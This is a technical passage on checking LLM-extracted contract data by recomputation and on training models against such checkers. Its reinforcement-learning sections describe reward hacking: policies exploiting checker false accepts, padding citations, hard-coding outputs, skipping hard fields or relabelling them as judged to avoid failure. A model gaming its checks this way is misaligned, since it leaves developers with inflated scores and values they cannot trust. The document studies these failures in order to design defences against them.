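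Not every mismatch should count as an error. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) describes a verifier that compares company, period, metric, accounting basis, scope and units before it uses any evidence, so it never treats a quarterly figure as a full-year figure. If any of these details differ, it doesn't mark the claim as false, because the right evidence may be elsewhere. A recomputation check can similarly return "cannot run" when a label isn't on the schema's list, and "fail" only when the label clearly names another period, entity or quantity.

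A person can review a new label and add it to the schema, as with missing aliases. Before using the longer list, the operator can test it on equal numbers from past documents, including wrong-role and harmless swaps.

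## Training a model against the check

Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If a recomputation check does the scoring, a pass earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Suppose the model writes eight derivation records for the Nordhaven fee total, and two of them pass. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each record's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Here a passing record gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73 and a failing one gets −0.58. The update makes the passing records more likely, whether they are right or wrong. If only one of the eight passes, it gets 2.65. A false accept (a wrong record that passes) that occurs once in a thousand records hardly matters in ordinary use, but training may draw a hundred thousand records, and a false accept that is the only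 pass in its group is reinforced especially strongly. It becomes more common, so later updates reinforce it more often.

Whether a policy learns to exploit a checker's errors depends on whether it can trigger them on purpose. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of checker errors in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that this matters more than how often the errors occur. They describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker wrongly accepted arithmetic answers containing the word "python". The policy trained with that checker got 0.6% of problems right, compared with 85.6% for one trained with an accurate checker. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it.

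### What published training runs reward

No published training run seems to base its reward on recomputed fields. In the closest work, *Fortune*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to answer questions about tables by writing spreadsheet formulas. A spreadsheet engine runs each formula. The reward is 1 if the result equals the reference answer, 0.2 if the formula runs but gives another result, and 0 if it doesn't run.

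Training against the check worked well for calculations. On FinQA, a set of questions about company reports, a 7-billion-parameter model's formulas were right 34.4% of the time before training. Training on examples from GPT-4o raised that to 58.3%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 69.2%. When the same model answered in text, its accuracy rose from 55.5% to 64.8%.

But the reward doesn't test which cells a formula reads. The formula `=24` would get the full reward wherever the answer is 24, and `=0` would get 0.2 on almost any question. The reference answer ensures that `=24` gets the full reward only when 24 is correct, but a recomputation check has no reference answer.

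*Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to recomputation with a reward term that compares the answer a model reports with the output of the program it wrote. The two can agree when both are wrong, so the paper gives the largest weight to a separate comparison with the reference answer.

Rewards for document extraction also rely on reference answers. *Extract-0* (2025) scores numbers by their relative difference from the reference and dates by their distance from it in time. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that favors matching field values and penalizes filling a field that should be empty, omitting a value, putting it in the wrong field or extracting too much text. A reward based on recomputation could be applied to unannotated documents, but it would lose the protection against these errors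 that reference answers give.

### Weak points and their defences

A policy could exploit a recomputation check in several ways:

| Weak point | Why a bad record can pass | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| A function that ignores its input | the output is the same whatever the cited text contains | the schema fixes the function for each field |
| The answer supplied as a parameter | the parameter determines the result, and the spans are decoration | every parameter needs a citation or a value in the schema |
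| Many extra citations | unused spans cost nothing, and one of them may be the right evidence | a penalty for spans that the function doesn't use |
| An over-wide span | a span that covers the whole page contains almost any number | a limit on what one span may contain |
| A generous tolerance | a wrong value falls within the permitted distance | the schema sets the tolerance |

Allowing only one function per field is too strict for many collections. Some contracts print a total and others list only the fees, so the schema for `total_fee_eur` may have to permit both reading a total and adding up amounts. Each extra function gives the policy another way to reach a value, so the list of permitted functions should be short.

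The simplest limit on spans is one number per citation. If the schema requires a whole list of fees, it has to specify where the list starts and ends. Otherwise, the policy could choose boundaries that produce a convenient total.

If a schema allows a wider tolerance for values flagged as approximate, a policy would soon learn to set the flag. The checker should accept the flag only with a citation to a word such as "about". The schema's minimum precision stops the policy from rounding 50,300 to 50,000 to get the same leeway.

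The policy can also avoid failures by leaving difficult fields empty, or by labelling a computable field as judged. If the reward is the share of submitted values that pass, leaving out a value that would probably fail raises the expected score. Dividing the number of passing values by the number of fields in the schema removes this incentive, but it also penalizes fields that are correctly empty.

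The penalties should be in place before training starts. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for a document-reading model in which 12 of the 34 components are penalties. Without them, the model would lose no reward for repeating itself or running past the end of the page. The developers also tested every component on constructed answers before training. For a recomputation check, someone could write one bad record for each row of the table above and confirm that it scores lower than an honest record.

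### The perturbation test

To find functions that ignore their input, the checker can edit a cited number in a temporary copy of the document, rerun the function and see whether the output moves as it should. These edits use the Nordhaven contract and the invented client table:

| Field | Edit to the cited text | Required change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| `total_fee_eur` | 12.4 becomes 13.4 | 50300 becomes 51300 |
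| `implementation_share` | 31.7 becomes 41.7 | 0.630 becomes 0.692 |
| `end_date` | 1 April becomes 2 April 2025 | 30 September becomes 1 October 2026 |
| `client_id` | Nordhaven A/S becomes Nordhaven AS | C-0417 becomes C-0932 |

A function that always returns 50300 fails the first test. The required output must come from a source other than the function being tested, such as a second implementation or a rule in the schema. Reviewed registry functions should rarely fail this test. It is more useful for free code and for chains of functions, where a later step can cancel an earlier one.

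The edit has to be large enough to change the correct output. Changing 31.7 to 31.71 leaves the share at 0.630 after rounding, so a record that really computes the share would look as if it didn't use its input. A function that returns the largest number in a row should also return the same value when a smaller number changes slightly. The checker should vary its edits and keep them hidden, or the policy could learn to respond only to predictable ones.

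*SimHack* (2026) applies a similar test to code, counting a program as hard-coded if it passes every example shown in the prompt but none of the held-out tests. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark on which models learned to list the expected labels instead of finding the rule behind them. One model did this on up to 74% of hard tasks. Checking answers on an equivalent, altered version of each task closed most of the gap between the reward and true performance.

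The perturbation test doesn't show whether the policy chose the right evidence. If the record for `start_date` cites the date of the agreement, changing "3 March" to "4 March" still moves the output by a day, as required. A total that leaves out the support fee also responds correctly to changes in the other two fees.

Changing an input and checking the output can also miss uncited constants. Suppose a function adds the first two fees, multiplies the sum by 1,000 and then adds an uncited 6,200. It returns the correct 50300, and raising the design fee by 1.0 still raises the output by the expected 1,000. Only the rule that every parameter needs support would reject this record.

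### Seven degraded verifiers

The best evidence on how evidence checks fail in training comes from a different task. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (November 2026), Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues trained models to explain why a set of access rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action. Each decision depends on up to ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can compute exactly which features account for each decision.

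The true score of an explanation is the harmonic mean (F1) of its precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that matter, and recall is the share of a sufficient reason that the explanation covers. If three features matter and the model cites eight, including those three, precision is 3/8, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.55. Citing only those three raises F1 to 1.

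Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven flawed versions of this scorer and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each. The exact scorer also graded every output, but the model never received those grades. The model's true score before training was 0.731. Where the table has two scores, they come from separate runs.

| Verifier | Flaw | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
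| Exact | none | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | tests only whether the cited features determine the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | ignores surplus features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | tests only whether the decision is right | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Noisy | misreads each feature's citation status 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse | can't distinguish some related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
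| Outdated | lacks one rule | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | uses a model to identify the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency verifier produced clear reward hacking, meaning the policy raised its measured reward while the result its designers wanted got worse. In the first run, the verifier's final score was 0.940, although the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations, and the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. With the exact scorer, the average fell below four in both runs. The verifier never penalized surplus features because they can't make a sufficient set insufficient.

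The outcome-only verifier failed in another way, by giving the model no learning signal in 137 of the 150 training steps. Nearly every answer soon contained the right decision, so all eight answers in a group usually earned the same reward, and subtracting the group's average left zero for each. With the exact reward, the true score reached an average of 0.871 over two runs.

#### Selection error

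Selection error measures how often a verifier would choose the worse of two answers. Arunkumar and colleagues constructed explanations for 60 cases, including faithful, partial and padded ones. They compared pairs with different true scores and counted how often the flawed verifier preferred the worse explanation, counting a tie as half. This audit requires no trained model, so a developer can run it before training begins.

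The outcome-only verifier scored 0.504, about chance, because faithful and padded explanations usually state the same decision. The outdated verifier often gave scores that were too low, but it ranked most pairs correctly and did no measurable harm. GRPO depends mainly on the ranking within each group.

The outcome-only verifier had the highest selection error but did less damage than the sufficiency verifier, because it produced so few updates. Arunkumar and colleagues found that damage grew with selection error multiplied by the share of steps that had a learning signal. For the same product, verifiers that scored answers too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too low.

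The study fitted this relation after the first set of runs, and the exact numbers did not hold in a second implementation. Compared with training on the exact reward, training against the sufficiency verifier reduced the true score in all ten repeat runs, but by only 0.017 to 0.096. The original reduction was 0.218, and the study doesn't explain the difference.

### From access rules to documents

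The padding result should carry over to any reward that depends only on whether the cited evidence is enough, because a policy that cites every amount in a contract will have cited the right ones. A recomputation check has some protection. Its record specifies which spans the function uses, so a program can count the unused ones, which the sufficiency verifier couldn't tell apart from the rest.

Wrong evidence is the greater danger in extraction. Suppose a correct start-date record is compared with two faulty ones. The first cites "1 April 2025" but submits 2 April, and the second cites the date of the agreement. The recomputation check ranks the correct record above the first but ties it with the second, because both pass. Its selection error over these two pairs is (0 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.25. On pairs that differ only in a number's evidence role, the check does no better than the outcome-only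 verifier did on explanations, although label checks break some of these ties.

A developer could run the same audit on a few dozen annotated contracts, using records with missing fees, wrong columns, surplus spans and smuggled parameters. The overall result would depend on the mix of faults, so the developer should report results for each type separately. The audit should also include faults from the policy's early outputs, since these are faults the policy can easily produce.

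The study's numbers are a poor guide to extraction. A contract has far more possible spans than the study's ten features, and no program lists all the valid evidence in a real document. The experiments covered only small models, and the main runs lasted just 150 training steps. Larger policies might find more loopholes. In one repeat, starting from a better-trained model raised the loss from a negligible 0.017 to 0.087. However, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of image questions, found that hacking became less common as model size increased.

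Arunkumar and colleagues also tested the padded model on real access rules. It had the highest combined score of the models they compared, 0.779, because it found nearly every relevant feature, but its precision was only 0.702. An evaluation of citations should therefore report precision separately.

### Rewards that score the evidence

Several training runs reward the evidence as well as the answer, but most compare it with spans or passages that people have marked as correct. *EAGER*, which trains a model to extract events and their participants from text, penalizes oversized spans. If a predicted span contains the whole correct span plus extra words, its score is:

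**max(0, overlap − extra words ÷ words in the correct span)**

Overlap is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two spans together. If the correct span is "in EUR thousands" and the model cites "Fees, in EUR thousands", the overlap is 3/4 and the penalty is 1/3, so the score is 3/4 − 1/3, or about 0.42. For a one-word span such as "12.4", one extra word reduces the score to zero.

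This reward term raised the average F1 score across seven datasets from 27.4 to 29.0, a larger gain than from any other single addition. With all the terms together, the score reached 30.8. According to the paper, the term is zero when no span is oversized. Taken literally, this means the term rewards a slightly oversized span more than an exact one, and the accuracy reward has to outweigh that difference.

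Another term in *EAGER* rewards text that appears verbatim in the source, much like a quotation check. It reduced invented text, but the model missed 2,422 more event participants than with the basic reward. This is probably because the term averages over the items the model submits, so leaving out a doubtful one raises the average. Every combination of rewards in the study increased omissions.

*Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained models to search for evidence and decide whether it supports or refutes a claim. A correct decision earns 2 points if the model cites all the correct passages, 1 point if it cites more than half, and 0 otherwise. The model earns up to one more point for the overlap between the cited and correct passages, and one for following the format.

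Without the weight, one model's coverage of the evidence fell sharply after 60 training steps, which suggests the model had found a shortcut to the right decision. With the full reward, the share of answers with both the right decision and the right evidence rose from 16.9% to 28.9% on one test set and from 19.0% to 49.1% on another.

The reward can still favor a model that cites unnecessary passages. Suppose a claim has four correct passages and the model makes the correct decision. It gets 2 × 0.5 + 0.75 + 1 = 2.75 points if it cites only three of them, but 2 × 1 + 0.2 + 1 = 3.2 if it cites all four among twenty passages. He et al. allow only three searches per claim, which limits how much a model can cite, but the penalty for extra citations would need to be larger for a long contract.

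*Reasoning-Table* (2025) combines the terms more strictly by multiplying the evidence score by the answer score, so a model that cites the right table cells still scores zero if its answer is wrong. *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents* (2026) matches each correct region of a page to only one predicted box, so five near-identical boxes around one figure count as one hit and four errors.

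#### Evidence checked by keywords

Yao and colleagues tested a check that takes less computation. Their models had to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. One reward checked outputs for keywords from the reference answer, and another also checked for words describing what was in the image. A larger model then judged how many of the trained models' outputs showed reward hacking.

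Adding the evidence check increased hacking at all four model sizes. The rate rose from 25.5% to 27.7% in the smallest model and from 11.9% to 14.1% in the largest. A model could earn the reward just by mentioning an object, even if it had not used that object. Some extraction rewards have the same weakness, because a model can quote a sentence without taking the value from it.

On questions about charts, Yao and colleagues had a model judge the evidence instead, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They attribute the improvement to the more reliable judge. But the task also changed, and the same model judged the evidence in both training and evaluation, which may have made the result look better than it was.

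### False accepts and false rejects

Studies disagree about whether false accepts or false rejects do more harm in training. When errors are random, theory predicts that the learning signal shrinks by the factor:

**J = 1 − false accept rate − false reject rate**

A checker that passes 10% of wrong values and fails 20% of right ones has J = 0.7, so learning should be slower but still move in the right direction. At J = 0 the model learns nothing, and below that it gets worse. The formula treats the two kinds of error alike, but the experiments don't:

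- Rad and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarize, compared the two on programming tasks with the same J of 0.3. The policy scored 14.6 with mostly false accepts and 16.0 with mostly false rejects, compared with 20.8 without errors.
- Mitsuhashi and colleagues found the opposite on school mathematics problems. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, random false rejects did more damage there than random false accepts.
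- In another study from the survey, repairing the false rejects of an ordinary mathematics checker raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.
- False accepts by weak software tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points in a further study, but barely changed accuracy on held-out tests.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different errors as one kind. Collapse comes from false accepts that the policy can trigger. Those it can't trigger act like noise, which can be harmless or harmful depending on how it enters the reward. Flipping the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups lowered performance by less than 2 points in one experiment, while flipping those of 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3 to 4.7 points.

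A recomputation check always gives the same record the same verdict, so few of its errors are random. Training can easily reinforce a false accept because it is rewarded every time. False rejects are also consistent, and they can push the model toward false accepts. For example, if the registry has no function for a monthly fee that rises every January, the checker can't recompute the correct total and rejects it, but it accepts the starting fee multiplied by the number of months. Training would then teach the model to ignore the increase.

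Before training, developers should look for frequent "cannot run" verdicts and add the missing functions. During training, a "cannot run" verdict caused by the policy's own record should earn no more reward than a failure, or the policy could learn to trigger it on difficult fields. If the software caused the verdict, for example because a conversion moved the text, developers should remove the document from the training set.

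Annotated contracts are useful even if there are too few to train on. The developer can score the policy on them every few steps and stop if the pass rate keeps rising while accuracy falls. Mixing an accurate reward into training takes more annotated contracts. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a trusted checker on every tenth step let stalled policies recover slowly. Preventing a collapse required the trusted checker on every second step, and the policy still produced the text that triggered the flaw.

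## Values that no declared function produces

A checker can't recompute the Nordhaven renewal risk, because no function turns "may renew this agreement by mutual written consent" into "medium". Other values could be recomputed if someone wrote the missing function or the schema settled a convention it leaves open. A schema that treated those values as judged fields too would give up checks that are still possible.

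### Why a value has no function

| Reason | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Missing function | the total of a monthly fee that rises by 2% every January | a function for stepped fees |
| Unstated convention | a part-year fee under "€12,000 a year, pro rata" | a rule for counting part of a year |
| Classification | `renewal_risk` is "medium" | criteria for low, medium and high |
| Background knowledge | a bill that mentions wattage is for electricity | a fact from outside the document |
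| Absence | the contract has no penalty clause | a passage to cite |

*DocMIDE* (2026), a paper on extracting data from page images, calls a field implicit if its value isn't on the page and has to be derived through a sequence of elementary operations. Any such field is a candidate for the registry, however many steps the derivation takes.

When a contract doesn't state a convention, the functions to compute the value already exist, but nothing in the contract determines which one is right. Suppose services cost €12,000 a year, charged pro rata, and run from 10 April to 31 December 2025. Counting days gives 12,000 × 266/365 = €8,745.21, a 30/360 convention gives 12,000 × 261/360 = €8,700, and charging for every month begun gives €9,000.

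A classification needs criteria. Renewal by mutual consent is less certain than automatic renewal, but the contract has no information about client satisfaction, so careful readers could defend either "medium" or "high".

Tungsten Automation's *Inferred or derived fields*, documentation for document-processing software, describes inferring the type of utility from words such as "power" or "sewage" on a bill. A word list could handle many bills, but someone has to supply the knowledge of which words indicate which utility, because the bill doesn't contain it. Choosing the right company for an ambiguous name can also require knowledge from outside the document.

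A conclusion drawn from the absence of a clause depends on the whole document. A search for "penalty" would miss a clause headed "liquidated damages", or a sentence that cuts the fee by 1% for each week of delay. The clause could also be in an annex that nobody scanned. A program can establish only that no term on a fixed list occurs in this version of the document.

Treating a failed search as proof of absence causes many false alarms. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of language models that check bibliographic references, found that verifiers with database access tended to flag a reference if even one database returned no match. They wrongly flagged 43% to 48% of valid references, compared with 5% for a cautious rule-based checker.

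### Four verdicts on published numbers

Audits of published numbers run into similar cases. Schwartz (2026), in *BootLoops*, describes a toolkit of scientific programs that a language model operates. One program replays published calculations in exact arithmetic, and each audit ends in one of four verdicts:

| Verdict on a published number | Similar case in extraction | What to do |
|---|---|---|
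| reproducible from the published inputs | `total_fee_eur` is 50300 | accept the value |
| determined only under unstated conventions | the part-year fee is €8,745.21 if days count | store the convention with the value |
| undetermined by what was published | `renewal_risk` is "medium" | treat it as a judgement, or leave the field empty |
| impossible to examine | the fee schedule is missing from the file | get the missing pages |

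One of Schwartz's examples is the US limit on ozone in outdoor air, 70 parts per billion. Compliance depends on a three-year statistic, which the regulation truncates to a whole number. A result of 70.9 becomes 70 and meets the limit, whereas rounding would give 71 and exceed it. Because the regulation states this rule, an audit can recompute every step from the public readings without having to assume whether to truncate or round.

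Schwartz describes the verdicts without reporting audit results, so the paper doesn't show how common each one is.

A recomputation check that returns only "pass", "fail" and "cannot run" has no suitable result for a value that depends on an unstated convention. The checker could try each convention on a reviewed list and report which ones reproduce the value to the person who maintains the schema. A match shouldn't count as a pass, because each additional convention gives a wrong value another chance to match.

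### Where ARATest stops

*From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) measures how far research claims can be checked mechanically. Its library, ARATest, has a catalog of relations, such as "A exceeds B on every named dataset". An AI agent picks a relation for each claim in a paper and binds it to numbers in that paper's tables. A program then tests whether the relation holds.

Of 243 claims from 33 research projects, 54 received a faithful test with evidence. The program found that 32 of these held and eight didn't. It left the other 14 undecided, half of them because the printed figures were rounded too coarsely. One failure exposed a real error in a paper, which states that its method trains 8.4 times faster than a rival, although the times in its own table give 8.66.

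The other 189 claims never got a complete test:

| Reason | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| needed another verification method | 123 | 65% |
| unresolved meaning | 49 | 26% |
| missing or unusable evidence | 16 | 8% |
| an experiment that nobody had run | 1 | 1% |

These figures come from the full catalog. Missing relations were a much bigger obstacle with a smaller catalog, where the agent skipped 219 claims and gave a missing relation as the reason for 111 of them. Often the claim stated a size, such as a 31.3-fold cost reduction, but the catalog could test only which of two figures was larger. Adding numeric relations raised the number of testable claims from 17 to 43. Extending a registry can therefore make many more claims testable before anyone needs a judge.

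If the catalog has no suitable relation, ARATest marks the claim as pending and leaves it untested, which is better than testing it with a relation that nearly fits. With the smaller catalog, reviewers withdrew five of the agent's 24 declarations because those five changed the claim, for example by replacing a rounded ratio with an inequality.

He and colleagues designed the catalog on the same 243 claims, so it would probably cover a smaller share of the claims in new papers. AI reviewers, not people, judged whether the declarations were faithful. The shares are also a poor guide to contracts and invoices, where most fields are dates, amounts and names.

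### Options and what they cost

| Option | Main cost | What is known about the stored value |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the registry | writing, reviewing and testing a function | it follows from the cited text |
| Split the field | a more complicated schema | the computed part follows from the text |
| Record the assumption | one more parameter to store | it follows from the text if the assumption holds |
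| Return null | a gap in the data | nothing |
| Ask a model judge | a model call, and errors at a rate someone has to measure | another model found it supported |
| Ask a person | expert time | a named person accepted it |

Some classifications become lookups once someone writes down the criteria. In *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs*, bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues (2026) describe a database they built of experiments that break down PET plastic. They looked up the type of reaction from the solvent instead of asking an LLM, because the solvent determines the type. Methanol, for instance, means methanolysis. The lookup left 922 of 5,563 records without a type because the solvent was unusual or missing.

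The renewal risk could be split in a similar way. A company might rate the risk as high if renewal requires the client's consent and fewer than 90 days remain in the term. This rule is crude, but anyone can read it and dispute it. On 1 August 2026 the Nordhaven contract has 60 days left, so the rating would be high. The program computes the days from `end_date`, and only the yes-or-no question about consent needs a judgement.

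Recording an assumption works well for the part-year fee. The database can store 8,745.21 with the note "by days, 365-day year", and a reader who later learns the right convention can recompute the fee without opening the contract.

A null value needs a recorded reason, because "the document doesn't give this" and "the system couldn't tell" have different consequences. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a system that summarizes factory shift logs. When the log contains no incidents, the system stores an entry that lists what it examined and states that it found nothing. A null field for penalty clauses could likewise store the sections and terms the program searched.

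*BatteryLake* (2026), a project that extracts battery test data, requires a supporting verbatim quotation for every non-null value. It distinguishes correct values, wrong values, correct nulls, and values given where the right answer was null. Evaluators should also count nulls given where the document does contain the value. Otherwise, a system could appear reliable by leaving most fields empty.

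### Error rates of model judges

An entailment model estimates whether a text supports a sentence, such as "The risk of non-renewal is medium". A language-model judge does the same from a prompt and can also propose a correction.

Hobbs and Hinson (2026, *GauntletScore*) tested such checkers on 29,320 claims that people had compared with a source text. Their system, which combines three models, had a balanced accuracy of 79.5% (the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected). That was level with the best result on the public leaderboard in November 2026. Two of the models, used alone, accepted 88% to 89% of supported claims but rejected only about two thirds of unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson own shares in the company that sells the combined system.

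These rates produce many false alarms when most values are supported. If 50 of 1,000 risk ratings are unsupported, a judge like one of those two models would flag about 33 of them and miss 17. It would also flag about 105 supported ratings, so about three quarters of its flags would be wrong.

Studies that compare judges with people give a wide range of results:

- In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a judge of whether quotations support clinical claims agreed with two annotators on 91.4% and 88.6% of 70 cases.
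- In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges agreed with people on 80.4% to 95.0% of claims. Two people agreed with each other on 87.8% of the claims that both labelled.
- In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a judge agreed only 69% of the time on whether the cited sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher did not.

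The figure is low because the sources had to support every part of the claim. A judged field needs the same standard, since a quotation about renewal terms might support only part of the reasoning behind "medium".

More expensive judges may not be better. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) found no statistically clear difference in factual checking among eight models with different costs. But six models had supplied the reference labels, so the study partly measures agreement among models.

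Judges also do badly on work that a program can do. In one ARATest experiment, the program found all 553 errors that the developers had planted in published tables. A language model given the same evidence found 342, and 319 when it could use a calculator, which it rarely did. Many of the misses are understandable, because the model often reported another contradiction in the table instead. But over five runs, the version without a calculator gave the same verdict each time on only 396 of 504 sets of evidence. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) similarly reports that 10% to 14% of a judge's verdicts changed when the requests were repeated.

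A judge needs the source text as well as the answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), showing a judge the document reduced its false alarms on supported claims from 43% to 15%. The judge prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) usefully forbids background knowledge and tells the model to ignore instructions inside the documents and to treat a missing step in the evidence as unknown, not false. If a field depends on background knowledge, the operator would have to supply the missing fact as another source.

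Broad quality scores are the least reliable. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) had a model score financial answers from 1 to 10 and compared the scores with experts'. Agreement was between 0.35 and 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier for seven named faults, such as outdated information, was 93.45% accurate. But each fault appeared in only about 7% of answers on average, so a classifier that never reported a fault could be about 93% accurate on a similar mix.

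#### When to ask a person

The plastics database shows that human time is most useful on records where automated checks disagree. For this database, bin Javaid and colleagues checked 112 records by hand and agreed with their model judge on 96. The sample was harder than the whole database because they deliberately included all 51 records on which the judge and a string-matching program disagreed. The judge was right on 43 of those 51.

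All 49 sampled records that both graders accepted were correct. The counts imply that people agreed with the judge on only four of the 12 records that both graders flagged, so a rejected record is worth reviewing, but rejection alone is a poor reason to delete it. Of the 120 suggested corrections from the judge that people reviewed, 59 fixed an error, 57 replaced one acceptable value with another, and four were wrong.

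Agreement between judges can also reduce the workload. When two of Hobbs and Hinson's models both confidently accepted a claim, they were right 98.7% of the time, but they did so for only a fifth of the claims. An operator should still have people check a random sample of accepted values, since two models can make the same mistake.

Reviewers may defer to a verdict they have already seen. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compares people who judged each citation from scratch with people who first saw GPT-4o's label. An operator who wants to measure a judge's error rate should hide its verdicts from the reviewers.

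### Who chooses the route

Commercial extraction services already ask the schema's author to mark inferred fields. In Google Cloud's Document AI, the author sets each field to "Extract" or "Derived", as described in the documentation page *Custom extractor with generative AI*. An extracted value comes with a text anchor that gives its location, but a derived value has no text or page anchor because the service infers it from context.

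Google's examples of derived fields include deducing a country from an address, counting the items in a table, and rewriting an invoice date in ISO form. The count and the date could each be recomputed from cited spans with a function, so leaving out the anchor gives up a possible check. The service also generates derived values one page at a time, so a field for whether a contract has a penalty clause would get a separate answer for each page.

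Other vendors make similar distinctions. AWS's *Blueprints* counts a social security number without its dashes as an implicit field. Microsoft's *Best practices for Azure Content Understanding in Foundry Tools* tells authors to choose "extract", "generate" or "classify" for each field, and gives risk level as an example of "generate". These labels mainly separate copied text from everything else, but a checker has to identify which values a function can reproduce.

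The Microsoft team that worked on shift logs came closer to this. They listed every output field in a spreadsheet and asked whether its value already existed in the input. This took hours, and over half the fields needed no model. They then marked each field in a registry as deterministic or as requiring a language model. If the model returns a different value for a deterministic field, the program keeps the source value and logs the difference.

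When the team used one prompt for everything, all the outputs were valid JSON, but none had all the required content. After the redesign and several fixes, all 15 test summaries had all of it. The logs were synthetic, and the test shows only that the required content was present, not that the model's judgements were right.

The model shouldn't choose whether a value is recomputed or judged, because it could avoid recomputation by labelling a difficult total as judged. Totals in the same column could then have quite different support from one contract to another.

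Schema authors can't foresee every document, though. A contract that runs "until completion of the project" has no computable end date, and another might print its own risk rating. The schema can allow for this with fallback routes and conditions that a program can test:

```
"renewal_risk": {
  "route": "judged",
  "allowed_values": ["low", "medium", "high"],
  "if_document_prints_rating": "copy and cite it",
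  "computed_inputs": ["end_date"],
  "may_decline": true,
  "send_to_person_if": "judge rejects the value"
}
```

The model can still report that a field doesn't fit its route. The value should then stay unverified until a person approves the change.

### Scoring answers and refusals

A model that may decline a judged field needs a reason to do so at the right time. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and declining earns a points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

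**p × 1 − (1 − p) × c = p(1 + c) − c**

Answering pays when this is greater than a, which means:

**p > (a + c) ÷ (1 + c)**

With c = 1 and a = 0.5, the threshold is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) uses this scheme with c fixed at 1 and different values of a. *TIAR* (2026) derives that the threshold falls to 0.5 if declining earns nothing. A model would then gain by submitting ratings that are barely more likely to be right than wrong.

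A penalty of c = 3 with a = 0 also gives 0.75. The two schemes are equivalent, because doubling each score and subtracting 1 turns 1, 0.5 and −1 into 1, 0 and −3. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so both schemes would produce the same updates.

The threshold should come from real costs. If a human review costs €5 and a wrong rating costs €30, the model should answer only when (1 − p) × 30 is less than 5, which means p is above 0.83. Setting c = 5 and a = 0 gives that threshold.

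Declining also has to be distinct from a correct null answer. If the reference answer is "not stated", a model that submits "not stated" should earn the full point, and one that declines should earn only a.

This scoring rule is only an incentive, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that it doesn't ensure that a model can accurately estimate its own chance of being right. Stating the rule in the prompt may also have little effect. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites one study in which models declined to answer about equally often whatever the stated penalty, and another in which an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty.

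#### Coverage beside accuracy

Coverage is the share of fields that the model answers. Accuracy among those answers can be misleading without it, as two invented systems with 1,000 judged fields each show:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 400 | 900 |
| Right | 380 | 810 |
| Coverage | 40% | 90% |
| Accuracy when answering | 95% | 90% |
| Score with c = 1, a = 0.5 | 660 | 770 |
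| Score with c = 9, a = 0 | 200 | 0 |

System A is more accurate but leaves 600 fields for people to fill. Which system is better depends on how much harm an error does, so a report should give both coverage and accuracy. A curve of accuracy against coverage is more informative, because a model trained with one fixed penalty gives only one point on it, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes.

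Reports should also give separate pass rates for computed and judged fields. If 3,800 of 4,000 computed values pass recomputation and a judge accepts 850 of 1,000 judged values, the combined pass rate is 93%. That rate counts values that a named function reproduced from their cited text together with values that only a model accepted. A developer could also raise it by sending failing totals to the judge instead of correcting them.

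### Should judged fields earn a training reward?

The argument for rewarding these values is that training otherwise does little to improve a model's ability to infer them. *EarlyDx* (2026) tests models on emergency department records, where 57% of the diagnoses that the evidence supports are never stated. General models without task training found 9% to 31% of these unstated diagnoses, while a 4-billion-parameter model trained for the task found 56%. A reward limited to computed fields would forgo that kind of gain and might train a model to neglect any field that needs inference.

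The argument against training on these values is that a person or a model has to decide which answers are right. Human labels are expensive, and a model judge that accepts a third of unsupported values gives the policy many errors to exploit, which leads to reward hacking. A judge that reads the policy's explanation is especially easy to exploit, because the policy can learn to write persuasive reasons for a wrong rating.

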